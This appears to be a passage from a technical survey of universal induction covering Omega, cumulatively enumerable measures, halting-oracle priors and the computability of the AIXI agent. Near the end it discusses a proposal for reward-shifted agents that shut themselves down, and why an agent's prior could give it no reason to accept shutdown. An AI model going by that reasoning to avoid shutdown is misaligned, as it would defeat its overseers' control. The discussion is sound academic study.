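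The digits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a machine halts when fed coin flips, are much harder for M to predict. Suppose Omega begins with 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. We can run all programs and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total reaches 0.625. After that, no three-bit program still running can halt, because it would add 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75.

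In the same way, we can use the first $n$ digits of Omega to determine which programs of at most $n$ bits halt. We list the outputs of those that halt and choose the first string that is not on the list. This string has no description of $n$ bits or fewer, yet a fixed program computes it from $n$ digits of Omega. The digits therefore have no description much shorter than $n$ bits, which makes Omega Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. By Levin's criterion, M gives the first $n$ digits a probability of at most $c\,2^{-n}$ for some constant $c$. Its log loss on a million digits is about a million bits, the same as for a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to every digit.

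The binary digits of Omega and the halting list contain much the same information, but the list takes far more digits to record it. Suppose the list goes through all binary strings in order of length and marks which ones are halting programs. Its first 1,048,575 entries cover the strings of at most 19 bits, so the first 19 digits of Omega determine all of them.

An upward-revising machine can also print Omega with a short program by displaying the current total in binary. When the total rises from 0.0111 to 0.1000, three digits change from 1 to 0, but the new string comes later in dictionary order.

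An upward-revising machine has no short program for the first $n$ digits of Omega with every 0 and 1 swapped. The running totals that approximate Omega increase, so their flipped versions move backwards in dictionary order. A freely revising machine can display these flipped totals with a short program. Suppose a $k$-bit program for an upward-revising machine settled on the first $n$ flipped digits. Its output would approach the correct string from below, while the flipped totals approached it from above. Once the two agreed, both would be correct, so an ordinary program could print $n$ digits of Omega and halt. That takes about $n$ bits, so $k$ must be at least about $n$. Schmidhuber proves with a different construction that some strings need about $n$ bits on an upward-revising machine but only about $\log n$ on a freely revising one.

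### Cumulatively enumerable measures

To get a prior from upward-revising machines, we can look at cumulative probabilities. For a semimeasure $\mu$ with $\mu(\epsilon)=1$, let $C_\mu(x)$ be the probability that the output is $x$ or comes after $x$ in dictionary order. This includes every output that begins with $x$, and every output that first differs from $x$ by having a 1 where $x$ has a 0:

$$C_\mu(x)=\mu(x)+\sum_{i\,:\,x_i=0}\mu(x_{<i}1).$$

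For example, $C_\mu(010)=\mu(010)+\mu(011)+\mu(1)$. Schmidhuber calls $\mu$ a cumulatively enumerable measure, or CEM, if $C_\mu$ is lower semicomputable. Despite the name, a CEM need not be a measure, since $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)$ may be less than $\mu(x)$.

The probability of a single string is the difference between two cumulative probabilities; for example, $\mu(010)=C_\mu(010)-C_\mu(011)$. As the lower bounds on both rise, the estimate of their difference can rise or fall, just as estimates of the ratios in M's predictions can. A CEM is therefore limit-computable but need not be lower semicomputable.

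Every lower semicomputable semimeasure is a CEM, apart from its value at the empty string, because every term in the formula for $C_\mu$ has estimates that only rise. The new class also contains measures that are not estimable, such as the one that puts probability 1 on the digits of Omega. That measure's cumulative probability at $x$ is 1 if Omega's digits come at or after $x$, which a program can confirm once its running total for Omega reaches $x$.

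The proof that the class has a universal member begins by listing all CEMs. A program goes through all procedures that might produce rising estimates of cumulative probabilities. At stage $n$ it processes the strings of at most $n$ bits from last to first in dictionary order. For each string it waits for a new estimate at least as large as the one for the string after it, since cumulative probabilities must not decrease in that direction. Once every string has a new estimate, the program adopts them all and moves to the next stage. If a suitable estimate never arrives, the program keeps the estimates from the last completed stage, which already define a CEM. Every procedure therefore yields a CEM, and every CEM appears in the list.

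The program then forms a mixture with positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, for example $\alpha_i=1/(i(i+1))$. Cumulative probabilities are sums, so the mixture's are

$$C_{\mu_0}(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,C_{\mu_i}(x).$$

These are again lower semicomputable, so the mixture $\mu_0$ belongs to the class, and it dominates every member because each has a positive weight. The same method does not work for all limit-computable measures, because a program cannot ensure that arbitrary estimates converge, although it can ensure that they rise and stay in order.

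The universal CEM dominates M, but M does not dominate it. The universal CEM's total loss on the halting list or on Omega stays below a constant, however many symbols it predicts, because an upward-revising machine can print each sequence from a short program. It assigns the first $n$ digits of Omega a probability that exceeds M's by a factor that grows like $2^n$.

The universal CEM's next-symbol probabilities are ratios of limit-computable numbers, so they are limit-computable, as M's are. Leike and Hutter require that an ordinary program be able to converge to an ideal predictor. The universal CEM satisfies this, as does M. It also keeps M's convergence guarantees for estimable sources, up to constants, because the proofs need only dominance. These properties are a good reason to prefer it to M if the aim is to cover more sources.

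Feeding coin flips to a universal upward-revising machine gives the same prior up to a constant factor. One direction of the proof uses the fact that the probability that the output has reached or passed $x$ can only rise with time. For the other direction, Schmidhuber builds a machine that divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible output, in dictionary order. Each interval's length is the current estimate of the probability that the output is exactly that string, and the coin flips pick a point on the line. As the cumulative estimates rise, the boundaries move left, so the point can only pass into the intervals of later strings. The machine can therefore always print the string whose interval contains the point, using only upward revisions.

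The choice of dictionary order makes the class asymmetric. The universal CEM loses about a million bits on the first million digits of mirrored Omega, by the argument about flipped digits. A mirror-image prior would do well on that sequence but badly on Omega. The average of the two priors is still limit-computable and does well on both sequences, but it also leaves out other limit-computable sequences.

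### Giving the whole construction a halting oracle

The other approach is to let every monotone machine consult a halting oracle, written $0'$. The universal prior $M^{0'}$ then assigns to each string $x$ the probability that a universal machine with this oracle prints a string beginning with $x$ when its input bits are coin flips. It dominates every limit-computable measure but is not limit-computable itself.

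Solomonoff's convergence proof carries over, with $M^{0'}$ in place of M. If a limit-computable measure $\mu$ produces the data, the expected sum of squared errors is at most

$$\frac{\ln2}{2}\,K^{0'}(\mu)+O(1),$$

where $K^{0'}(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ with the oracle. The approximate losses on the first million symbols of the three example sequences, ignoring constants and small logarithmic terms, are:

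| Prior | Halting list | Omega | Mirrored Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | At most 20 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Universal CEM | Constant | Constant | 1,000,000 bits |
| $M^{0'}$ | Constant | Constant | Constant |

The oracle in this construction can be any infinite sequence whose entries the machines can look up. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the same definition with an oracle that holds a snapshot of all available data.

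A very large number can also take the place of a halting oracle. Let $M(x\mid N)$ be the version of M whose machines receive the whole number $N$ as an extra input. Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues (2012), in *Limit complexities revisited [once more]*, prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}M(x\mid N)=M^{0'}(x).$$

The left-hand side is the lower limit, roughly the smallest value to which $M(x\mid N)$ keeps returning as $N$ grows.

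One half of the proof replaces the oracle with $N$-step simulations, which give the same answers once $N$ is large enough. A million digits of Omega require an enormous $N$, because the time needed to compute $n$ digits grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

The other half shows that $M^{0'}$ dominates the lower limit. A program with a halting oracle considers raising $M(x\mid N)$ to at least some fraction $r$ for all $N$ above a threshold, along with the values of $x$'s prefixes where necessary. It uses the oracle to check whether the total probability would stay at or below 1 for every such $N$, keeps the change if so, and moves on to the next combination of string, fraction and threshold. If the values were already at least $r$, the change alters nothing and is always kept. The accepted fractions therefore yield a semimeasure at least as large as the lower limit. The program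 approximates this semimeasure from below with the oracle, so $M^{0'}$ dominates it and hence the lower limit.

### How revision compares with an oracle

A universal machine that can freely revise its output also defines a prior when fed with coin flips, if we ignore the runs that never settle. Chernov and Schmidhuber show in *Prefix-like Complexities and Computability in the Limit* that, for every infinite sequence, the probability that the machine settles on exactly that sequence equals its probability under the halting-oracle prior $M^{0'}$, up to a constant factor. This prior therefore has the full coverage of the oracle construction but, like it, is not limit-computable. The universal CEM is limit-computable because its machines may revise their output only upward.

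For finite strings, the probabilities under the two models also agree up to a constant factor, but the lengths of the shortest programs can differ. An oracle machine can use its oracle to detect where its program ends. A freely revising machine has no oracle, so its program may have to include its own length. If the oracle machine needs 1,000 bits, this adds at most about 10 bits plus smaller terms. Chernov and Schmidhuber prove that gaps of nearly the maximum size occur for infinitely many strings. This refutes Schmidhuber's earlier conjecture that a string's probability on a freely revising machine is at most a constant multiple of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length of its shortest program on that machine.

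For upward-revising machines, Schmidhuber had proved a similar relation between probability and program length, also with a logarithmic gap. *A coding theorem for Enumerable Output Machines* (Poland, 2004) removes the gap by changing the definition of a description. Chernov and Schmidhuber report that the new definition resembles one in which a string of input bits counts as a description if the machine settles on the same output whatever bits follow, so the machine no longer has to detect the end of its program. Under Poland's definition, the shortest description accounts for a fixed fraction of an object's probability, so a high probability always implies a short description. It is unknown whether the same holds for $M^{0'}$ on infinite sequences, or even for M.

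### Should a prior allow for uncomputable worlds?

Extending universal priors to limit-computable sequences matters for prediction only if the data might come from an uncomputable source. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that there is little need to allow for one. It appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can carry out every effective procedure, and concludes that the computable measures cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. It also cites John von Neumann's claim that he could build a machine to do anything a critic could precisely describe as beyond machines. But the halting list is precisely defined, and no program can print it. The Church–Turing thesis alone does not settle whether nature can produce such a sequence, which is a question for physics.

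In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber considered computable universes and observed that computing all of them may take much less information than computing only ours, since a short program can run every program in turn. In 2000 he widened the class to universes whose history can be described by a machine that is free to revise its earlier output. In such a universe, the laws of physics might be simple and computable, while the apparent noise comes from a subroutine whose output cannot be printed by a monotone machine, which never revises what it has printed. Every initial part of the history would still stop changing after finitely many revisions. Schmidhuber knows of no physical evidence against describable probabilities.

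Schmidhuber's example of such noise is the halting list, which is an unfortunate choice because M predicts nearly all of it. Omega would be a better example, since M predicts its digits no more accurately than a fair coin does. Schmidhuber accepts that such noise may be undetectable in principle, so the hypothesis that our universe contains it may be untestable.

In the same paper he argues for the opposite restriction, which he finds more plausible. If running time matters at all, he sees no reason to exclude only what is uncomputable, since a computable process can still take absurdly long. He imagines a programmer who runs all universes by the fastest method and is less likely to reach a stage the longer it takes to compute. The resulting speed prior implies that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a short and fast algorithm that physicists could discover.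 It also gives our universe a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ of lasting $2^n$ times longer than it has so far, if its later states are not much easier to compute than its early ones. The prediction about decay can at least be investigated, but it depends on what this imagined programmer would do.

In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling sealed boxes, each of which they claim is a halting oracle that answers one question an hour. Scientists test a box and find no errors. An artificial intelligence whose prior covers only computable worlds forbids the purchase, because it gives halting oracles zero probability and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai thinks people would eventually believe the aliens, so the prior fails to capture what we mean by induction.

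How badly M predicts such a box depends on the questions. If the scientists fix a computable list of questions in advance, the answers are like the halting list, and M loses about 20 bits plus smaller terms on the first million answers, which the box would take 114 years to give. But the scientists could also ask whether the running total for Omega ever exceeds 1/2, then whether it exceeds 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each of these is a halting question, and each answer gives one more digit of Omega. M would then predict the answers no better than chance, no matter how long the box had been right, while $M^{0'}$ would lose only a constant number of bits.

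*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) took up the problem again in a forum discussion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that M competes with computable ways of reasoning about the universe and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. Dominance supports this reply, since anyone whose forecasts a program could compute, including someone who believes in halting oracles, can beat M by at most a constant number of bits on any sequence. Abram Demski, another participant, pointed out that other uncomputable priors dominate M and so have the same guarantee. Yudkowsky's reply therefore defends M against computable rivals but gives no reason to prefer it to the universal CEM or $M^{0'}$.

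Dai then proposed a game in which only the number of correct guesses counts. A being with a hypercomputer always chooses the symbol that M considers less likely, so M is wrong every time. A player who always guesses 0 does better and is right about half the time. This is because M gives the first $n$ symbols a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so the sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin and contains equally many zeros and ones in the long run.

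Yudkowsky answered that logarithmic loss is the proper measure, and that on such a sequence M's probabilities would approach 1/2. Both points are sound. M loses at least one bit per symbol here, but by dominance it loses at most a constant more than a fair coin. Its total excess over one bit per symbol is finite, so its probabilities must approach 1/2. No computable forecaster can improve on M's total loss by more than a constant. M is penalized for a preference that becomes vanishingly small, but a decision-maker relying on M who must choose one of two options would still lose every round.

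Dai also questioned whether beliefs have to be computable numbers. The busy beaver number BB(100) is the longest running time of any halting machine with 100 states, and it is far too large to calculate. A person could believe that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), be offered a payoff of BB(101) for guessing it, and accept the bet because BB(101) is larger, which they can know without computing either number. The theorem about logarithmic loss does not cover this person. Matching every computable forecaster is therefore not the same as matching every decision that a computable reasoner can make.

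Dai's objection also applies to stronger priors. $M^{0'}$ gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for oracle machines, and the prior at each higher level has a similar gap. Dai considered weighting hypotheses by the length of their definitions in set theory instead, but that prior excludes a device that decides every set-theoretic statement.

He also gives a general argument based on Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot be defined in a given number of words. Take any definable prior $P$, choose an extremely small probability that is easy to name, and let $x$ be the first string to which $P$ assigns less than that. If $P$ has a short definition, so does $x$, so a prior that favours everything with a short definition should have assigned $x$ a higher probability. One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that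 this definition is not a description in the sense used by M, because no program can use it to compute $x$. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds $x$. The argument resembles the diagonal argument and likewise implies that every definable prior leaves out something definable.

In that post Dai also asks whether an AI that approximates M would do as well as any other agent we could build, even if it never held the right beliefs about the box. For prediction, dominance guarantees this for M itself if the other agents run on ordinary computers. An agent with a box wired into its reasoning could do much better. But an agent that uses M could also query the box, and its hypotheses are programs that can read the answers in its history. Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalised M learns to predict symbols that follow from earlier ones by a computable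 rule, even if the earlier symbols are uncomputable. An agent that uses M could therefore use a halting oracle without a hypothesis that describes the oracle, provided the agent chooses to query it.

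## The AIXI agent and how computable it is

M can learn to predict the answers of a halting oracle, but it doesn't determine whether a question is worth asking. AIXI makes such decisions by using a mixture of environments instead of M. It takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture, including the rewards that later knowledge makes possible.

### A mixture of environments

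AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which take the actions as inputs and give probabilities for the percepts. They have to be *chronological*, which means that percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:\infty})=\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:\infty})\qquad\text{whenever }a_{1:t}=a'_{1:t}.$$

A chess program that replies to your tenth move is chronological. A program that first looks up your eleventh move is not.

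AIXI considers all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. Its universal mixture gives each of them a weight $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Like M, $\xi$ is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it mixes over. After a history $h_{<t}$, the weight of $\nu$ becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\|a_{<t})/\xi(e_{<t}\|a_{<t})$. Only percepts change the weights, because actions are inputs to the environments.

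The probability of a whole sequence of percepts must be lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, consider requiring this of the probability of each next percept instead, but the mixture over the resulting smaller class is not in that class.

### Discounting and the value of a policy

The reward at step $t$ has the discount $\gamma_t$, and $\Gamma_t=\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\cdots$ is the total discount from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted reward, divided by this total:

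$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\frac1{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf E_\nu^\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\Bigm|h_{<t}\Bigr].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value.

The discounts determine how far ahead the agent looks. With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, the next 459 steps carry at least 99% of the remaining discount, regardless of the agent's age. With $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, reaching 99% takes about $99t$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. In both cases, the reward at step $k$ always has the discount $\gamma_k$, so, as Leike notes, the agent never changes how much weight it gives to a reward at a given step.

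Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an environment that rewards the agent only once, when it first takes a certain action. If this happens at step $t$, the reward is $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. An optimal policy exists if the rewards are bounded, the discounts have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

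The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ satisfies a recursive equation:

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\frac1{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\bigl(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V_\nu^*(h_{1:t})\bigr).$$

AIXI is the policy that takes a maximising action when $\nu$ is the universal mixture $\xi$. If we expand the equation and leave out the common denominator, AIXI's action is the $a_t$ that attains the outermost maximum in

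$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\Bigl[\gamma_t r_t\,\xi(e_{1:t}\|a_{1:t})+\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\bigl[\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}\,\xi(e_{1:t+1}\|a_{1:t+1})+\cdots\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The sums average over percepts because the agent can't choose them. Each later maximum is inside the earlier sums because the agent sees those percepts before it chooses the corresponding action. With two actions and two percepts, planning ten steps ahead involves about a million branches.

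*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the agent with the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI is optimal by definition in this sense, but it need not get the highest reward in any particular environment. The definition also leaves open whether AIXI eventually acts optimally in the environment it is in.

### When exploring is worthwhile

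Suppose only two environments remain, A with posterior weight 0.8 and B with posterior weight 0.2. The action "left" always gives a reward of 0.6. The action "right" always gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent has $m$ steps remaining and sums its rewards without discounting.

"Left" reveals nothing, because it pays the same in both environments. An agent that always goes left gets $0.6m$. An agent that goes right once knows afterwards which environment it is in. It expects 0.2 from that step. For the remaining $m-1$ steps, it goes left in A and right in B, which gives an average of $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times1=0.68$ per step. The total is

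$$0.2+0.68(m-1)=0.68m-0.48.$$

This is more than $0.6m$ if $m$ is greater than 6, and at $m=6$ the two options are tied.

| Steps left | Always left | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.32 |
| 100 | 60 | 67.52 |

If exploring is worthwhile at all, the agent should do it immediately, because going left first lowers its expected reward by 0.08 and gives it no information. The benefit of exploring comes entirely from being able to choose again after seeing a percept. If the agent had to fix all its actions in advance, it would always go left.

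AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration because the calculation already includes the value of information. Under geometric discounting, with $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$, going right first has a value of $0.2+0.48\gamma$, so the agent explores if $\gamma$ is greater than 5/6. The decision depends on the prior as well as the horizon. If B had a weight of only 0.01, exploring would be worthwhile only with at least 149 steps remaining.

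For a fixed policy, the value in a mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their posterior weights. The optimal value can be lower than the weighted average of the individual optimal values, because the same policy has to be used in all the environments. In the example, an optimal agent told at the start whether it was in A or B would expect $0.68m$. Without being told, it expects 0.48 less, because it loses reward while finding out which environment it is in.

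### No program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, we could build a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever from the first time it does anything else.

This environment has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. While AIXI follows its own policy, it learns to predict its rewards, so its estimate of its future reward tends to 0 and eventually falls below $w$. But the environment's weight never falls below $w$, because the environment never contradicts the data. Since deviating in this environment would give reward 1 forever, deviating is worth at least $w$ under the mixture. AIXI should then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it was already taking the best action.

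Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines and small enough $\varepsilon$, no computable policy is even $\varepsilon$-optimal, a possibility the argument above leaves open. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value after every history. They add an environment that at some point sends a signal encoding the number $n$. Action $\alpha$ then gives reward 1/2 forever. Action $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever if the $n$-th program halts, and otherwise the environment produces no more percepts. If this environment has weight 1/2 and an ordinary universal mixture has weight 1/8, the value of the better action is higher by at least 1/8. Any policy that is optimal to within 1/9 therefore has to solve the halting problem.

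Their main results for infinite horizons are:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows an environment that never ends | Limit-computable ($\Delta_2$) | Computable ($\Delta_1$) |
| Knows an environment that may end | $\Delta_3$, and not $\Delta_2$ for some environments | Limit-computable, but not computable for some environments |
| AIXI with the recursive value | $\Delta_3$, and never computable | Limit-computable, but not computable for some machines |
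| AIXI with the iterative value | $\Delta_4$, and not $\Delta_2$ for some machines | $\Delta_3$, and not $\Delta_2$ for some machines |

A $\Delta_3$ policy is one that a program with a halting oracle can find in the limit. A $\Delta_4$ policy requires the next stronger oracle. The recursive value is defined above, and the iterative value is an older definition.

### Why ties are a problem

A program can approximate AIXI's value function in the limit. It replaces the probabilities under $\xi$ with their current lower bounds and plans up to a finite horizon. Improving the bounds or extending the horizon never decreases the total, since no reward is negative. The program then divides this total by its current estimate of $\Gamma_t\,\xi(e_{<t}\|a_{<t})$ to estimate the value. The ratio can move up and down but converges, as with M's predictions.

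If one action is better than another, their estimates eventually settle into the right order. If the two are tied, the order may keep changing. In the exploration example with six steps left, the estimates for "left" and "right" might be 3.61 and 3.59, then 3.599 and 3.601, and so on. Either action would be fine, but a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate never settles on one.

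A rule such as "choose $\alpha$ if there is a tie" does not help, because the agent's program can't detect ties. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which detecting ties would answer a $\Pi_2$ question, such as whether a given program prints infinitely many symbols. Action $\beta$ always pays 1. Action $\alpha$ leads to a mixture of infinitely many cases. In the $i$-th case, it pays 1 forever if the given program ever prints an $i$-th symbol, and otherwise the environment ends. The actions are tied if and only if the given program prints infinitely many symbols, so an agent that favours $\alpha$ in ties chooses $\alpha$ in exactly that case. No ordinary program can determine this even in the limit.

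Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but their proof for the recursive value has two gaps. It uses a special environment rather than the universal mixture, and the difficulty depends on the tie rule, since an agent that favours $\beta$ could always choose $\beta$ in that environment. They prove only that exact recursive AIXI is incomputable and at most $\Delta_3$. If a universal mixture produced only finitely many ties, a program with the right answers for those histories built in would converge to exact AIXI. So the usual method of approximation fails if there are ties, but the theorems do not rule out every other method.

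### Accepting a small loss

The problem disappears if the agent accepts a small loss. Leike and Hutter prove this by rounding the values to a grid, but there is a simpler argument. Suppose the program keeps its current action until another action's estimate is higher by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Once every estimate is within $\delta/4$ of the true value, each switch improves the true value by more than $\delta/2$. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the program can switch only finitely often. The action it settles on is at most $\delta$ worse than the best one. In the tied example, the program would stay with its first choice.

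Small losses at successive steps can add up, so the tolerance should shrink over time. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2^t$ at step $t$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$. This makes $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI limit-computable for every universal machine. Since Leike and Hutter let the permitted loss tend to zero at any computable rate, the agent loses very little by giving up exact optimality.

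Choosing actions is easier for an agent that knows its environment if the environment is certain to continue, because such an environment is a measure and therefore estimable. If the discounts are also estimable, the program can ignore everything beyond a sufficiently distant horizon, search the remaining finite tree, verify that its action is good enough, and stop. Ties also do less harm here, because the program can choose $\alpha$ by default and switch to $\beta$ only once the error bounds prove that $\beta$ is better. With two actions, it therefore switches at most once.

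The search is still far from practical. With $\gamma_t=0.9^t$, the program has to look 51 steps ahead to cover at least 99.5% of the total discount. If each step has two possible actions and two possible percepts, the search has about $5\times10^{30}$ branches.

If the environment may end, Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on how hard the agent is to compute are the same for an agent that knows the environment as for AIXI. AIXI is therefore hard to compute because probability may be lost, and not just because it has to learn. AIXI can't avoid this possibility, because no program can list all and only the environments that never end.

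### The older definition of value

Hutter originally defined AIXI's value by planning up to a horizon $m$ and then letting $m$ grow, as a natural extension of the search methods used in game-playing programs. The value of a policy under this iterative definition is

$$W_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\frac1{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m})\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k,$$

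where the policy determines the actions. The formula weights each reward by the probability that the history lasts until step $m$. The recursive value weights it by the probability that the history lasts until the agent gets that reward. If an environment never ends, the two definitions agree.

The recursive and iterative agents can disagree badly if the environment may end. Suppose that $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 immediately and then ends the environment, while $\beta$ gives a reward of 0.01 and then 0 forever. The recursive agent chooses $\alpha$. The iterative agent chooses $\beta$, because it only counts rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that the iterative agent does not maximise expected reward.

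The iterative value is also harder to compute, because a longer horizon adds rewards but removes histories that have ended, so the total can rise or fall. The value is $\Pi_2$ instead of limit-computable, which raises the upper bounds for both exact and $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI by one level.

The extra difficulty is unavoidable for some universal machines. Leike and Hutter change the environment with the signal so that $\beta$ gives reward 1 only while a given program keeps printing, and the environment ends if the program stops. The iterative agent values $\beta$ at 1 if the program prints forever and 0 otherwise. The better action again leads by at least 1/8, so a tolerance of 1/9 does not help. With a fixed, finite lifetime, the horizon doesn't grow, and both definitions give the same upper bounds.

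The same problem affects knowledge-seeking agents, variants of AIXI that maximise the information they expect to gain instead of their reward. If they plan for a finite number of steps, they have the same upper bounds as recursive AIXI. With discounting over an infinite future, these bounds rise by one level, because the agents' measures of information can fall as the horizon grows. Leike and Hutter avoid infinite horizons for information in their limit-computable version of BayesExp, an agent that alternates between seeking knowledge and seeking reward.

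### What an anytime algorithm provides

A program for $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is an anytime algorithm. For any given history, its choice of action eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-optimal and stops changing.

A program that could compute the necessary running time from the history could also compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, which no program can do for some universal machines. The program's choice can also get worse with more time, going from a good action after a minute to a bad one after an hour. Because the history changes at every step, a running time that was long enough at one step may not be long enough at the next.

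Sterkenburg's objection about forecasters who must give a prediction by a fixed time also applies to agents. If a computable rule determines when an agent stops computing and acts, the agent's policy is computable, and for any computable policy there is a computable environment that rewards only deviations from it.

Limit-computability does not guarantee speed. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing resources needed for brute-force approximations grow very rapidly with each linear improvement in intelligence, measured by expected reward over all computable environments.

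### Lost probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret an environment's lost probability as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends with a percept, so an agent that receives no new percept can never act again. They prove that each policy's value stays the same if the environment, instead of ending, moves permanently to a state with reward 0. The agent therefore treats death as worth 0, even though nobody specified a reward for it.

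Adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behaviour, because death always has a value of 0. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.3 per step for as long as it lives, and one of its actions ends the environment. Living has a value of 0.3, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living has a value of $-0.7$ and death still has a value of 0, so the agent chooses to die. In an environment that never ends, subtracting 1 would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

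Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would try to shut itself down once it was capable enough, without an explicit condition for when to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way. The mechanism also requires the agent to expect no percepts after a shutdown. No percept can confirm this, so an agent whose prior favoured further negative rewards after a shutdown would have no reason to shut itself down.

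An agent that survives also becomes more confident that it is safe. Suppose it compares a risky environment, which ends with probability 0.1 at each step, with a safe one that never ends but produces percepts with the same relative frequencies. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one by 0.9. Only the agent's death would count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. After 50 steps, the ratio has fallen by a factor of about 194, so an agent that initially considered the risky environment 100 times more likely now considers the safe one about twice as likely, even if the risk is real.

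Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to zero along the history it actually experiences. The result does not cover actions the agent avoids. For example, if the agent never jumps off a cliff, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe.

### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program may stop producing output because it is a defective predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each distributing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

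To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for handling this set. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility across all measures in the set. In effect, the agent assumes that the worst possible future follows whenever a prediction is missing.

In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discounts are $2^{-t}$. If ending means death, always taking action 2 has a value of

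$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\times2^{-t}\times2=\frac23,$$

while always taking action 1 has a value of 1, so the safe action is better. Under the other reading, the missing futures still contain rewards, and the smallest possible reward is 1. The expected reward at step $t$ from always taking action 2 is then at least $1+2^{-t}$, and the value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}(1+2^{-t})=\frac43.$$

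Now the risky action is better. The pessimistic agent is the bolder one here because even its worst case is better than death.

If 0 is the smallest possible reward, the worst future gives reward 0 forever and has the same value as death, so the agent follows the same policy whether it treats lost probability as death or as ignorance. The two readings differ when the rewards are shifted. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the expected value equally under every measure in the set, so an agent that treats lost probability as ignorance doesn't become suicidal.

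The ignorance reading also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable for a lower semicomputable environment if the utility is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. Under the death reading, the usual value function may not be lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative. But this does not improve on the result that $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

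Another option is to rescale the probabilities with Solomonoff's normalisation. Leike and Hutter show why this can matter for an agent that seeks entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its percepts are. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action $\alpha$ has a 0.1 probability of producing a percept that reveals which environment the agent is in. Action $\beta$ has a 0.5 probability of producing a percept that is the same in both environments. Without rescaling, $\alpha$ has an entropy of about 0.43 bits and $\beta$ has 0.5, so the agent chooses $\beta$ and learns nothing. Rescaling raises the entropy of $\alpha$ to one bit and lowers that of $\beta$ to zero.

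## Whether a universal agent learns to act well

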